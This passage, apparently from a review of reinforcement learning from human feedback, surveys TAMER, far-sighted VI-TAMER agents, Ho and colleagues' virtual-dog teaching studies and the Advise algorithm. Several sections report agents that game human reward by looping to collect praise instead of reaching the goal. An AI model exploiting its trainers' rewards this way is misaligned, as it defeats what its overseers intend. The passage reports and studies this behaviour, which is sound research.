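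The effect on learning was clearer and in the opposite direction. The ordinary agents learned to play significantly better than both kinds of misbehaving agent, even though the researchers switched off the deliberate mistakes for the final tests. The experiment doesn't distinguish between two possible explanations. One is that feedback on bad moves helps an agent tell poor placements from terrible ones, but doesn't help it choose the best. The other is that the misbehavior frustrated trainers and made their feedback worse.

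The study also gives a better idea of how reliably TAMER worked with ordinary people. After 720 placements, 47 of the 79 agents in the second experiment cleared more than 100 lines per game, but 23 cleared one line or none. Only two cleared 5 to 20. Training mostly either worked well or failed completely, which is not visible in an average like 65.89. Some failures may be due to the misbehaving agents, as 60 of the 79 trainers had one.

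In 2013, Li, Hung and colleagues tried giving trainers more information instead (*Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*). They recruited people online to train a Tetris agent as often as they liked over seven days, and analyzed data from 51 of them. One group saw the ordinary game. Another also saw a bar chart of the lines the agent had cleared in each game so far. The third saw a chart of the agent's uncertainty about each placement, which the researchers hoped would direct feedback where the agent needed it most.

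| Chart shown | Trainers | Key presses compared with no chart | Lines per game after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | | 926.5 |
| Past performance | 16 | 165% more | 1,241.8 |
| Uncertainty | 19 | 390% more | 645.1 |

Both charts significantly increased the amount of feedback. People who saw the uncertainty chart gave the most, but their agents played worst. Li and colleagues explain this with the management saying "you get what you measure." In their account, people who saw the agent's score tried to raise it, and people who saw its uncertainty tried to lower it.

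This is plausible because the program measured uncertainty by how far the current board was from the most similar boards that had already received feedback. Any press therefore lowered the bar, even if the trainer had misjudged the placement. Li and colleagues also found that people who saw this chart spread their feedback over a wider range of boards, including many with a tall stack in the middle that they thought would teach the agent little. *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward* (Li, Whiteson and colleagues, 2015), a longer version of the study, simulated trainers who were distracted in this way and concluded that the distraction could account for the poor results.

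However, the differences in lines cleared were not statistically significant, so they could be due to chance. The experiment does show that a simple chart can make people train for longer and press more often. As in the 2012 study, there is no sign that more feedback alone leads to better agents. This matters for TAMER because the algorithm counts every nonzero press as a correct label and cannot detect a careless one.

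### Five behaviors on a robot

Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013), in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, used TAMER on the humanoid robot Nexi. The trainer moved an object around the room and held a remote control with one button for +1 and one for -1. Nexi sensed the object's distance and direction, and could turn left, turn right, move forward or stay still. To predict the reward for an action, the program averaged the feedback that action had received when the object was in similar positions. It gave less weight to feedback from less similar positions, so that a few early punishments wouldn't stop the robot from ever trying an action again.

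Knox taught Nexi five behaviors: going to the object, stopping at a conversational distance from it, turning away from it, turning from side to side unless the object was in front, and moving as if the object repelled it from behind. He used the same algorithm each time and changed only his feedback and the way he moved the object. Going to the object took 27.3 minutes of active training. The others took between 4.7 and 9.5 minutes each, though Knox taught them later, with more practice and a better strategy.

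In nearly all the failed sessions, what the trainer saw didn't match the robot's data about its own action or the object's position. Nexi took time to speed up, so its software could start a turn before the trainer could see it, and feedback then went to the wrong action. The researchers made each action last 1.5 or 2.5 seconds so that trainers could see which one they were judging. They also assumed slightly longer reaction times than for Mountain Car, up to 0.8 seconds. At other times the object moved out of the cameras' range, and the robot kept acting on the object's last known position while the trainer judged the robot by the real one. After the researchers added an alarm for this, the robot learned the four remaining behaviors in consecutive sessions.

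The study shows that someone can teach a physical robot several behaviors in minutes using only praise and punishment. The only trainer was the algorithm's designer, so the study doesn't show how well this would work for other people. The failures illustrate a weakness of TAMER, which treats feedback as a label for a particular state and action. The label is wrong whenever the trainer sees a different state or action from the one the program has recorded.

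### Rising standards

Even a trainer who sees everything correctly may label the same action differently at different times. In their first paper, Knox and Stone called human reward a moving target, because people expect more as the agent gets better. Knox and colleagues argue that people reward improvement rather than absolute quality, and give the example of teaching a dog to touch a colored circle on a wall. The trainer first rewards the dog for approaching the wall. Once the dog does so reliably, the trainer gives fewer and weaker rewards for approaching and saves the larger ones for touching the wall, then for touching it higher up.

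In response, Knox and Stone used a learning algorithm that makes small updates and gives more weight to recent feedback, so that new labels gradually replace old ones. This works if the trainer starts to punish behavior that used to earn praise, but not if the trainer just stops praising it, as the dog trainer might. TAMER doesn't learn from silence, so its prediction for approaching the wall would stay as high as before, and the agent would keep approaching the wall without trying anything new. Telling the Tetris trainers to punish more when they wanted a change avoided this problem, but it also meant that they weren't teaching entirely as they would have on their own.

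In 2009 Knox and Stone acknowledged that they had not tested whether trainers' standards rise. Their main evidence was the decline in feedback to Cobot, which could equally have come from boredom. If standards do rise, changing the learning algorithm alone would not solve the problem, because the label would depend on the agent's policy as well as on the state and the action, and H(s, a) does not include the policy.

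## What happens when an agent maximizes the sum of human rewards

TAMER ignores future rewards, but a far-sighted agent could in principle need less training, because the trainer could reward it for reaching the goal and let it find the route. Knox and Stone spent several years testing agents that maximize the sum of human rewards, treating them like rewards written by a programmer. When reaching the goal ended the task, the most far-sighted of these agents usually learned to avoid it.

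In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), Knox and Stone pointed out that systems learning from people tended to discount future reward more heavily than programs learning from a programmed reward, a pattern nobody had noticed. Programs of the second kind rarely use a discount factor below 0.9. Systems that learned from people had used 0 (TAMER), 0.7 (Cobot), 0.75 (Sophie and a later system) and 0.9 (two others). The only higher figure, 0.99, came from a prosthesis controller that acted every 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away still counted for only 13% of its value. Some of these figures were unpublished, and Knox and Stone got them by writing to the researchers. Nobody had explained why heavy discounting should suit human reward.

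### Positive circuits

Suppose a robot is four steps from its goal, the trainer gives +1 for each step along the route, and the task ends when the robot arrives. With a discount factor of γ, the return is 1 + γ + γ² + γ³. The robot could instead walk in a five-step loop elsewhere. If the trainer presses "good" for three of those steps and "bad" for the other two, the loop averages +0.2 per step. A robot that receives 0.2 on every step forever has a return of 0.2 / (1 − γ).

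| What the robot does | Gamma 0.9 | Gamma 0.99 | Gamma 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the four-step route and stops | 3.44 | 3.94 | 4 |
| Walks in the loop forever | 2 | 20 | infinite |

The robot goes to the goal when gamma is 0.9 but loops forever when gamma is 0.99, even though the trainer punished two-fifths of the steps in the loop. The behavior switches at a gamma of about 0.946. A trainer could try raising the reward for the last step, but it would have to exceed 17.5 to outweigh the loop when gamma is 0.99, and no finite reward would be enough when gamma is 1.

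Knox and Stone call such a loop a *positive circuit*. Any task that lets the agent return to a place it has been contains loops. People's bias toward praise, first measured with Sophie, makes it likely that at least one of these loops gives the agent more reward than punishment. Knox and Stone also found the bias in their earlier data. Of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents on Tetris or Mountain Car, 45 gave more positive than negative reward, and the other gave equal amounts.

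Researchers who design programmed rewards had been writing about such loops since at least 1998. A programmer who finds a loop can rewrite the reward rule, but a trainer would have to make sure with every press that the rewards in each loop in the task never add up to more than zero. Knox and Stone thought this might be "severely unnatural".

### Agents that collected more reward and did worse

*Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) brings together six experiments on the problem. The first two used *episodic* tasks, in which reaching the goal ends the attempt and the agent starts again with no credit carried over.

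The first experiment used a fixed model of the rewards given by each of the 19 people who had earlier trained Mountain Car agents. For each model, a new agent maximized the predicted rewards over 4,000 trips, and this was repeated at 15 discount factors (gamma) from 0 to 1. Any trip that reached 400 steps was stopped. With gamma at 1, the agents for all 19 models ended with the worst possible score, failing to reach the top of the hill within 400 steps. With gamma at 0.99, the agents for 18 of the 19 models ended with that score.

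These agents had learned to maximize predicted human reward, as designed. For each of the 19 models, the agent collected more of it per trip with gamma at 1 than with gamma at 0. Many reached the goal in the early trips but stopped doing so as they got better at maximizing reward. Knox and Stone watched five of them, and each repeated roughly the same circuit until time ran out.

However, the 19 people had been training myopic agents and might have given different rewards to an agent that was driving in circles. In the second experiment, Knox and Stone had each person train an agent with the discount factor being tested. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to teach a simulated robot frog the way to water. The frog's maze had 30 squares, and the shortest route took 19 moves. The frog moved every 0.8 seconds, and training stopped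 after it reached the water five times or took 300 steps.

The learning algorithm later received the name VI-TAMER in a 2013 paper by Knox and Stone, *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*. It adds up TAMER's predictions, H(s, a), with a standard planning method called value iteration, which calculates for each state

new V(s) = the largest value, over all available actions, of H(s, a) + γ × V(next state).

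The agent had a map that showed where each move led. It updated its estimates for all 30 squares about 40 times between moves, so it nearly always acted on the best plan for the rewards it currently predicted. If it failed, the cause was therefore the objective, not poor planning. With gamma at 0, it chose actions as TAMER does.

After exclusions, 42 trainers remained. Success fell steadily as gamma rose. Knox and Stone show the results in a chart, but the counts for four of the five groups can be inferred from their significance tests. The agent reached the water all five times for 10 of 10 trainers with gamma at 0, 7 of 8 at 0.7, 5 of 10 at 0.9 and 1 of 7 at 1. The groups are small, but the difference between gamma at 0 and gamma at 1 is far too large to be explained by chance.

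The trainers' rewards suggest that positive circuits were the cause. Within each group, the agents that never reached the water were the ones whose trainers had given the highest ratio of praise to punishment, which would be hard to explain without positive circuits. Knox and Stone also searched the 42 learned reward models for positive circuits, meaning loops whose rewards added up to more than zero. They found at least one in 35 of the models (83%), including half of those from people who had mostly punished.

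Two-thirds of the trainers gave more praise than punishment. With gamma at 0 all of them did, but with gamma at 0.99 or 1 most gave more punishment. One person whose agent had a gamma of 0.9 wrote that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked." Trainers may have changed their approach to suit the agent. The ratio of praise to punishment would also fall even if they hadn't, because an agent that wanders around a maze makes more bad moves for its trainer to punish.

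### A task that never ends

The agent avoids the goal because reaching it ends the rewards. One remedy would be to subtract a constant from every reward, large enough to make them all negative, so that reaching the goal stops the punishment. Knox and Stone rejected this because it only works if every possible ending is a good one. When every reward is negative, the agent will end the task as quickly as it can, even by failing.

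They instead made the maze *continuing*, so the agent treats reaching the water as a move back to the start and its return keeps accumulating. In the earlier example, the four-step route now earns +1 on every step forever, which is worth 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100 with gamma at 0.99. The loop is still worth 20, so the robot heads for the goal.

In a continuing task, the zero point of the trainer's scale also stops affecting the robot's choice. Suppose every reward drops by 2. In the continuing task, the route is then worth -100 and the loop -180, so the robot still prefers the route. In the episodic task, the same change lowers the route's value from 3.94 to -3.94 and the loop's from 20 to -180, which reverses the robot's choice. A habitually generous trainer can therefore ruin an episodic task, but does no harm in a continuing one if the agent plans perfectly. The route must still earn more reward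 per step than any loop. If the trainer praises pacing up and down as warmly as making progress, the agent has no reason to make progress.

Knox and Stone repeated the maze experiment in this form with 107 trainers. Success rates were about the same for every gamma below 1. At 0.99, the best setting, 19 of 23 agents reached the water five times, compared with 14 of 20 at 0.9 and 12 of 23 at 1. Knox and Stone had expected the drop at 1 because an undiscounted sum makes little sense for a task that never ends. In the groups with gamma at 0.9 or below, agents that received a higher proportion of praise did better this time. According to Knox and Stone, nobody had previously trained a far-sighted agent successfully with live human reward alone.

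The far-sighted agents did no better than the myopic ones on the task itself. To find out whether they had learned anything more, Knox and Stone gave two further tests to the agents that had reached the water all five times. In one, they started each agent from ten different squares off the best route. Of the 19 successful agents with a discount factor of 0.99, 18 found the water from all ten squares, and agents with lower discount factors did so less often. In the other, they blocked the best route two squares before the water.

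| Gamma | Agents that found a way around the block |
|---|---|
| 0 and 0.7 | none |
| 0.9 | 1 of 14 |
| 0.99 | 9 of 19 |
| 1 | 1 of 12 |

A myopic agent has learned only which moves earn praise, which doesn't help when one of those moves becomes impossible. An agent that adds up rewards can learn that the region around the water is worth reaching and use its map to find another way in. The block test supports this explanation better than the ten-square test does, because agents with different discount factors may have visited those squares different numbers of times during training. Even with gamma at 0.99, more than half of the agents failed to get around the block, probably because their trainers had taught them a mixture of the goal and the moves.

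### When the agent updates only what is nearby

VI-TAMER can update every square 40 times between moves because there are only 30 squares. In a larger task, an agent has to choose which states to update, and most reinforcement learning algorithms, including Q-learning, mostly update states close to the agent. Knox and Stone built a version that also does this, called aVI-TAMER, which simulated sequences of 40 moves from the agent's current square and updated the squares along them.

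Knox and Stone compared the two algorithms in the continuing maze with gamma at 0.99. VI-TAMER first reached the water after an average of 93 steps, and aVI-TAMER after 272. Far fewer aVI-TAMER agents went on to reach it ten times. aVI-TAMER also made fewer updates per step, but Knox and Stone doubt that this mattered much, because four times as many updates would have let it search less than one move further ahead.

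The proposed explanation is that trainers praise more than they punish. Every square starts with a value of 0. Because most rewards are positive, updating a square usually raises its value, and a square the agent never updates stays at 0. A loop near the start that averages +0.2 can climb toward a value of 20 while the squares around the water are still at 0. The agent then stays in the loop, so the trainer never gets to praise the moves that would lead it out. Maps of the learned values fit this explanation, since many squares far from the agent had never been updated. In a continuing task, the trainer's zero point doesn't affect a perfect planner, but it does affect an agent that compares squares it has updated with squares still at their starting value of 0.

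Starting with high values for unknown squares would encourage exploration, but the agent would then ignore its trainer's feedback for a long time. This would frustrate the trainer and lose the fast learning that makes human reward attractive. Knox and Stone suggested starting from an estimate of the average reward instead, but did not test it.

With aVI-TAMER, making the task continuing did not clearly improve performance. Agents that had completed one perfect run were less likely to relapse in the continuing version (4 of 11, versus 7 of 9 in the episodic one), but with so few agents this could be chance. The fifth experiment reused the 19 Mountain Car reward models with an algorithm that also favored nearby states. The continuing version did better at every gamma from 0.3 upward, by as much as 153 steps per trip at 0.99, but performance still declined above 0.7 and was especially poor above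 0.9.

The last experiment added a black pit to the maze, closer to the start than the water was. Entering the pit sent the agent back to the start. Gamma was 0.99 again, and 59 people each trained one of the two algorithms in either the episodic or the continuing version. VI-TAMER did best in the continuing version and much worse in the episodic one. In the episodic version, aVI-TAMER agents were significantly more likely than VI-TAMER agents to reach the water ten times, although aVI-TAMER is the weaker planner. Knox and Stone suspect that it was less likely to find the positive circuits, in which case weaker planning helped because the objective was wrong.

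Knox and Stone recommended myopic agents for practical applications, where agents can rarely plan perfectly, and treated far-sighted learning in continuing tasks as a research problem. This supplied a reason for the heavy discounting that earlier designers had chosen without justification. The evidence comes from two small test problems and one two-key interface, and Knox and Stone warn that other interfaces or instructions could give different results.

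### Two theories of what a teacher is doing

Knox and Stone showed that agents go wrong when they maximize the sum of human rewards, and traced the problem to people's generosity with rewards. A group of psychologists and computer scientists led by Mark Ho asked why these rewards add up so badly, and concluded that people do not mean them to be added up.

In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) distinguish a reward, such as the taste of honey, from the value of an action that leads to one, such as opening the jar. In one example, a mentor praises a student, Allen, for writing short, clear sentences, a style Allen doesn't care for at first. After graduating, Allen keeps writing this way although the mentor no longer reads his work. If praise were simply a reward to collect, he should drop the style once the praise ends, as an animal abandons a path that no longer leads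 to honey. Ho and colleagues conclude that feedback from another person works best as information about the value of an action.

The six-square floor shows what goes wrong if an agent adds up signals of this kind. With gamma at 0.9, the three moves from the start to the charging station have action values of 8.1, 9 and 10. The first value already includes everything that follows it, so the whole route is worth 8.1. If the trainer reports these values and the agent treats them as rewards, it calculates 8.1 + 0.9 × 9 + 0.81 × 10 = 24.3, counting the same 10 points three times. The agent can get a higher total by stepping right and left between the first two squares, where the reports are 8.1 and 7.29. Repeating those moves forever gives a discounted total of about 77, so the agent never charges its battery, even though the trainer has reported every value correctly.

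Ho, Littman and colleagues, in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), had already turned the question into an experiment, and Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), extended it. They compared two hypotheses about what kind of learner people expect to be teaching:

- **Feedback as reinforcement.** The learner treats feedback as a reward and chooses actions to maximize the discounted sum. The teacher's job is to set up incentives that make the desired behavior pay best.
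- **Feedback as communication.** The learner treats feedback as a sign of whether an action was right, and infers which policy the teacher has in mind.

For the second kind of learner, the 2019 article uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence. The learner begins with a probability for each policy the teacher might want, and after some feedback

P(policy | feedback) ∝ P(policy) × P(signal 1 | policy) × P(signal 2 | policy) × ...

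Each factor is the probability that the teacher would have sent that signal if the policy were the intended one. Praise for moving right from a certain square is evidence for every policy that moves right there. The learner gains nothing by repeating the step for more praise, because a second "good" only confirms what it has already inferred.

Ho and colleagues looked at which kind of learner people's feedback could successfully teach. They did not fit either model to people's behavior, because the models describe learners and the participants were teachers. To tell the two kinds of learner apart, they used positive circuits. A teacher who expects a reward-maximizing learner should avoid creating positive circuits, or remove them once the learner starts to exploit them, but a teacher who is using feedback to communicate has no reason to do either.

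### Training virtual dogs

A dog started in the bottom left corner of a nine-tile grid and had to reach a house in the top right by going up twice and right twice. The other four tiles were a garden it had to avoid. Mechanical Turk participants responded to each of the dog's steps on a scale from an electric shock (-1) to a few treats (+1), with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between.

In the first experiment, 39 people judged 24 single steps, each by a different dog, which together covered every possible move. The researchers added up what one dog would have received for the loop in the earlier example, walking up the path, cutting down through the garden and returning to the start. The six steps earned a total of +1.20 on average, or 0.2 per step. With gamma at 0.99, the feedback from 38 of the 39 people would have led a reward-maximizing dog into some loop with a positive total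 reward.

Participants may have assumed that the dog thought only about its next reward. In that case, we couldn't tell the two hypotheses apart, because a myopic reward-maximizer and a learner that reads feedback as a sign both do whatever earned praise. Ho and colleagues therefore asked what the dog would prefer, and about nine in ten people said it would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing. In the 2019 analysis, 36 of the 39 gave feedback that created a positive circuit even by their own account of the dog's preferences. This makes the myopic explanation less likely, though a person can believe a dog would like a sequence of treats without believing it would plan a detour to get them.

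Another possibility was that people saw praise as a message but treats and shocks as incentives, and that the mixed scale blurred the distinction. Ho and colleagues checked this with 80 more people. Half had a scale of physical responses (a shock, a tap, a rub and a biscuit), and half had only scolding and praise. By the same test as before, 36 of the 40 people in the first group and 35 of the 40 in the second created a positive circuit.

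In the 2019 analysis, 15 of the 39 participants rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones, as the communication hypothesis predicts. Another 16 punished any step into the garden and rewarded any step onto a path tile, even one that led away from the house. The researchers had not predicted this second pattern, which they call state training. These participants may have been teaching the dog to stay on the path before teaching it the full task. State training works even worse than the first pattern for a reward-maximizing dog, because the dog can earn praise at every step by pacing back and forth on the path.

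A teacher who judges separate dogs has no chance to withdraw rewards once a dog has learned. In the next experiment, 37 people trained one dog over eight "days". The dog was scripted to improve whatever the person did, perform perfectly on days 6 and 7, and walk the six-step loop on day 8. The loop still earned +0.67 on average, and 24 of the 37 people gave it a positive total. When another 41 people watched seven perfect days before the loop, the average fell to +0.19, which is not significantly different from zero. This group still rewarded the correct steps along the path, but less than at the beginning.

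This result supports the communication hypothesis least. With enough time, people reduce their rewards for steps the dog has mastered, as a teacher using incentives should. Ho and colleagues reply that such a teacher could easily have made the loop's total negative, and that other loops may still have had a positive total. But their model doesn't predict the decline either, because it treats a correct step as equally correct on day 2 and day 12. The decline fits better with the idea that feedback depends on how the learner has been behaving, which COACH's designers tested directly.

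### Learners that took advantage of their teachers

In the last set of experiments, the dogs actually learned. Each of 540 people trained one of six learning algorithms for ten days of at most ten steps each. Four of the algorithms maximized reward, two by trial and error, as Sophie did, and two by planning with a map, as VI-TAMER does. The other two inferred the intended policy. In one version of the experiment, the dog took a random action 20% of the time, and in another it took no random actions. In the third, the learner was a four-year-old boy called Alex, who had to get to the bathroom without walking on a white carpet.

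The researchers first used simulated teachers to check that all six algorithms could learn the task in the time available. A teacher that gave a large reward for reaching the house, and moderate punishments for entering the garden or walking backward, succeeded with every algorithm. A teacher that rewarded each correct step succeeded mainly with the two algorithms that inferred a policy.

The human teachers got results like those of the second simulated teacher. In all three versions, learners of every kind learned to stay on the path. Those that inferred a policy went on to the house, while those that maximized reward mostly stayed outside and collected praise. In each version, people were significantly more successful at training the policy-inferring learners.

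People also kept giving the rewards that the learners were exploiting. They rewarded reward-maximizing learners about as much as the others for steps along the path. When the dog sometimes moved at random, they gave slightly more of this reward to the algorithms that planned with a map, which were the best at exploiting it. In that version, the planning algorithms also reached the house less often than the trial-and-error ones. As with the pit in Knox and Stone's maze, algorithms that were better at maximizing reward tended to be worse at doing what their trainers wanted.

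### What the evidence supports

These results rule out the idea that most people set up rewards so that a reward-maximizing learner will do the right thing. They give less support to the claim that people are deliberately communicating. Someone could intend a treat as an incentive and not notice that the learner can keep collecting reward by repeating a loop. Ho and colleagues observe that such positive circuits are a common mistake even among people who understand reinforcement learning. The third set of experiments partly answers this objection, since participants could see the dog wandering back and forth for their praise. But working out why a dog is misbehaving is harder than seeing that it is, and participants had at most 100 steps to work it out. State training, which 16 of the 39 people used in the first experiment, does not fit either hypothesis well. Ho and colleagues accept that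 other strategies are possible and that people may use rewards both as incentives and as communication.

The two research programs also seem to have reached different conclusions about whether trainers adapt. Most of Knox and Stone's trainers punished more than they praised when the agent was far-sighted, while the people training virtual dogs and children in Ho and colleagues' work hardly changed their rewards. Part of the difference comes from what the researchers measured. Knox and Stone compared total praise with total punishment, and that balance shifts whenever an agent makes more bad moves. Ho and colleagues looked at rewards for the same correct steps. People may also be more willing to punish a robot frog with a key press than to shock a dog or scold a child.

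For someone designing an agent, the pattern of the rewards matters more than the teacher's intention, and the studies agree on this. Human reward gives information about what the trainer wants the agent to do in the current situation. But the sum of rewards also depends on things like how generous the trainer is, whether the task ends, and whether some loop of actions earns more praise than blame, so it is a poor objective for many episodic tasks.

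Making the task continuous, with the dog returning to the start after each success, would probably have helped some of the dogs. If a teacher rewards only correct steps, the path to the house brings close to +1 per step and the loop through the garden brings much less, so the dog would choose the path. The change would not reliably help a dog whose teacher praises every step on a path tile, because pacing there brings about as much reward as going home.

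A myopic agent avoids the loops but can't find another route when the usual one is blocked. In principle, a learner that treats feedback as communication could do both, by inferring the trainer's goal from the feedback and then planning for it. One of the two policy-inferring algorithms in the 2019 experiments was a step in this direction, since it considered only policies that would be optimal if each tile were good, bad or neutral. In the two versions with dogs, it learned more slowly than the algorithm that allowed any policy. From praise for walking along the path, it first inferred that the path tiles were good, and the teacher then had to show it that only the house was.

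## Advise: treating feedback as a label on the right action

The virtual dogs learned only from their teachers. Many tasks also have a programmed reward, or task reward, so an agent with a trainer has two sources of information that can disagree. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, described the two as complementary. The task reward is flawless because it defines success, but it provides little information about any single action. Human reward provides much more, although people make mistakes.

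### Eight ways to add a trainer to a task reward

Knox and Stone took two reward models, H(s, a), from TAMER agents that people had trained on Mountain Car. One was typical and the other was the best of 19. A new agent learned from the task reward with Sarsa, using H as a guide. Knox and Stone tested eight ways of using H over 500 trips. They later named the first four methods in this table, and the other labels are descriptive.

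| Method | How the agent uses H |
|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Adds a multiple of H to the task reward |
| Q augmentation | Adds a multiple of H to Q, both when choosing actions and when learning |
| Action biasing | Adds a multiple of H to Q only when choosing actions |
| Control sharing | Sometimes takes the action with the highest H, and otherwise chooses by Q |
| Change in potential | Adds to the task reward any rise or fall in the highest H available, from one state to the next |
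| Starting values | Starts Q at a multiple of H |
| Extra input | Uses H as one more feature for predicting Q |
| Extra action | Can choose "do what TAMER would do" as an action |

The difference between reward shaping and action biasing matters most for what followed. Suppose the robot is on the bottom middle square of the six-square floor, early in learning. Its Q is 0 for stepping right and 0.2 for stepping left, and H is 0.5 for right and -0.5 for left. In action biasing with a weight of 1, the robot adds H to Q when it chooses an action. This gives 0.5 for right and -0.3 for left, so it steps right. It then updates Q from the task reward alone. In reward shaping, the robot instead adds 0.5 to the task reward for that step, so the praise becomes part of Q and Sarsa passes it back to earlier squares.

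Reward shaping can therefore bring back positive circuits. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that, under a few assumptions, a fixed bonus is sure to leave the best policies unchanged only if it equals the change in some score attached to each state. Without discounting, these changes add up to zero around any loop, so the agent gains no net bonus by going in circles. Knox and Stone's change-in-potential method follows this rule. For reward shaping, action biasing and control sharing, they instead cut the trainer's influence by 2% after every trip, so that in the long run only the task reward counts.

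Action biasing earned the most task reward over the 500 trips with both models, and control sharing came second. They were the only methods to earn more than the better TAMER model did by itself. The change-in-potential method had little effect. Knox and Stone suggest that human reward shows which action is better in a given state, but not which states are better. However, the trainers may also have adapted to TAMER, which cannot use information about states.

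The results also depended on Q's starting values. Sarsa alone did best with high values, but most of the combinations did best with low ones. If the estimates start too high, each attempt at an action lowers that action's estimate, so steering the agent toward the trainer's favorite actions makes them look worse than the ones it hasn't tried.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, Knox and Stone (2012) retested the four named methods on Mountain Car and on a second task, balancing a pole on a moving cart. They also varied the weight on H, because the first study had reported only the best weight for each method. Action biasing and control sharing again did best. Reward shaping, the method researchers most often proposed, made no significant difference on the pole task even at its best weight. Knox and Stone concluded that a method did better the more directly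 it affected the choice of action, and worse the more it changed the updates to Q.

They also let a trainer step in while the agent was learning from the task reward. The agent recorded where it had recently received training and gave H more weight in similar situations, but this weight faded without new training. Both methods tended to beat Sarsa alone, but one of the researchers did all the training, and there were only three runs per condition, too few for a statistical test.

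### From labels to probabilities

Action biasing uses feedback to choose actions, but it turns each press into a number and adds that number to Q. Someone has to decide how many points of task reward a "good" is worth, and how quickly its influence should fade. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, removed the need for this conversion. Their algorithm, Advise, treats each press as a label, "right" or "wrong", on the action the agent has just taken. It then calculates how likely each action is to be right.

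The calculation needs one number from the designer, the consistency C, which is the probability that a label is correct. Suppose an action is as likely to be good as bad before any feedback, so the odds are 1 to 1. A trainer with C = 0.8 calls a good action "right" 80% of the time and a bad action "right" 20% of the time. By Bayes' rule, one "right" multiplies the odds that the action is good by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. One "wrong" divides them by 4. If D is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" labels, the odds are (C / (1 − C))^D, which as a probability is

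P(action is good) = C^D / (C^D + (1 − C)^D).

With C at 0.8 and D at 2, the odds are 16 to 1 and the probability is 0.94. Three "right" labels and one "wrong" give the same result. If C is only 0.55, a D of 2 gives a probability of just 0.60. If C is 0.5, the labels are random and the probability stays at 0.5 no matter how many there are.

This formula judges each action separately, so several actions in a state can be good. For their experiments, Griffith and colleagues assumed that the trainer has a single best action in mind for each state. Praise for one action then counts against the others, and the probability that action a is the best one is proportional to

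C^(D for a) × (1 − C)^(sum of D for all other actions).

Dividing by a factor that all the actions share simplifies each action's weight to (C / (1 − C))^D. Suppose that on the bottom middle square, stepping right has a D of 2, stepping left has a D of -1, and the robot has no labels for up or down. With C at 0.8, the weights are 16 for right, 1/4 for left and 1 each for up and down. They add up to 18.25, so the *feedback policy* chooses right with probability 0.88, up and down with 0.05 each and left with 0.01.

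The example also shows a drawback of the assumption. Moving up from this square is as good as moving right, since the robot reaches the charging station one move later either way, but the labels for "right" have lowered "up" to 0.05.

The agent also learns from the task reward, using *Bayesian Q-learning*. This version of Q-learning keeps a range of plausible values for each Q instead of a single estimate. By sampling from these ranges many times and counting how often each action comes out on top, the agent estimates the probability that each action is best. To combine the two policies, Advise multiplies them and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

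combined policy ∝ policy from task reward × policy from feedback.

At first the robot has learned nothing from the task reward, so it gives each of the four moves a probability of 0.25, and the combined policy is the same as the feedback policy. Suppose it later learns from experience, perhaps because the bottom right square turns out to be slippery, and now gives up a 95% chance of being the best move, right 3%, and the other two moves 1% each. Multiplying by the feedback weights gives 0.95 for up and 0.03 × 16 = 0.48 for right. After rescaling, the robot goes up with probability 0.66 and right with probability 0.33. The trainer's labels still affect the robot's choice, but enough experience outweighs them, so their influence doesn't have to be reduced on a schedule.

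Multiplication is the correct way to combine two sources if their errors are independent and their uncertainty estimates are accurate. Bayesian Q-learning's uncertainty estimates are only approximately accurate and tend to shrink too soon, so Griffith and colleagues had to tune a separate exploration setting by hand.

### Pac-Man and Frogger with a simulated teacher

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of two arcade games. In Pac-Man, the agent had to eat two food pellets on a 5-by-5 grid while avoiding a ghost. In Frogger, it had to cross a 4-by-4 grid with two cars and two water hazards. Winning added 500 points, losing subtracted 500, and each step subtracted 1.

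The teacher was a program called an oracle. Before the experiments, a person had marked the best action in every state. Advise assumes that each state has only one best action, so where several were equally good, the researchers took 10 points of task reward away from all but one. The oracle responded to each action with probability L, and its label was correct with probability C. The researchers compared Advise with action biasing, control sharing and reward shaping, all built on the same Bayesian Q-learner.

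In the table below, a score of 0 means that the agent earned as much reward over 300 games as the same learner without feedback, and higher scores are better. The published table swaps the L and C values for 10% feedback with those for 55% correct feedback. I matched them to their results using the paper's text and a further test, in which action biasing fell well below the baseline in Pac-Man when 55% of labels were correct.

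| Feedback | Game | Action biasing | Control sharing | Reward shaping | Advise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action, all correct (L = 1, C = 1) | Pac-Man | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| | Frogger | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| 10% of actions, all correct (L = 0.1, C = 1) | Pac-Man | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| | Frogger | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Half of actions, 80% correct (L = 0.5, C = 0.8) | Pac-Man | 0.25 | -0.18 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
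| | Frogger | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Every action, 55% correct (L = 1, C = 0.55) | Pac-Man | -0.33 | -2.87 | -0.47 | -0.01 |
| | Frogger | 0.05 | -0.32 | 0 | 0.02 |

Advise did best in six of the eight tests. Its advantage is clearest when feedback is nearly random. In Pac-Man, the other three methods then did worse than an agent with no teacher, while Advise gave the labels almost no weight and did no worse than that agent. Action biasing beat Advise in Pac-Man when half of the actions received feedback and 80% of it was correct. Griffith and colleagues think action biasing gave the feedback too much weight, which pushed the agent harder toward the goal but not hard enough to trap it in loops. Action biasing's small lead in Frogger with 55% correct feedback is well within the variation between runs.

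The comparison favored Advise, because the researchers gave it the true value of C. They tuned the other methods for perfect feedback and kept those settings when the feedback got worse. In another test of action biasing in Pac-Man, a large reward per label helped when 80% of labels were correct, but the best reward was zero when 55% were correct. This supports their complaint that the right reward per label depends on how reliable the teacher is. It also means retuning would have removed some of the worst scores in the table.

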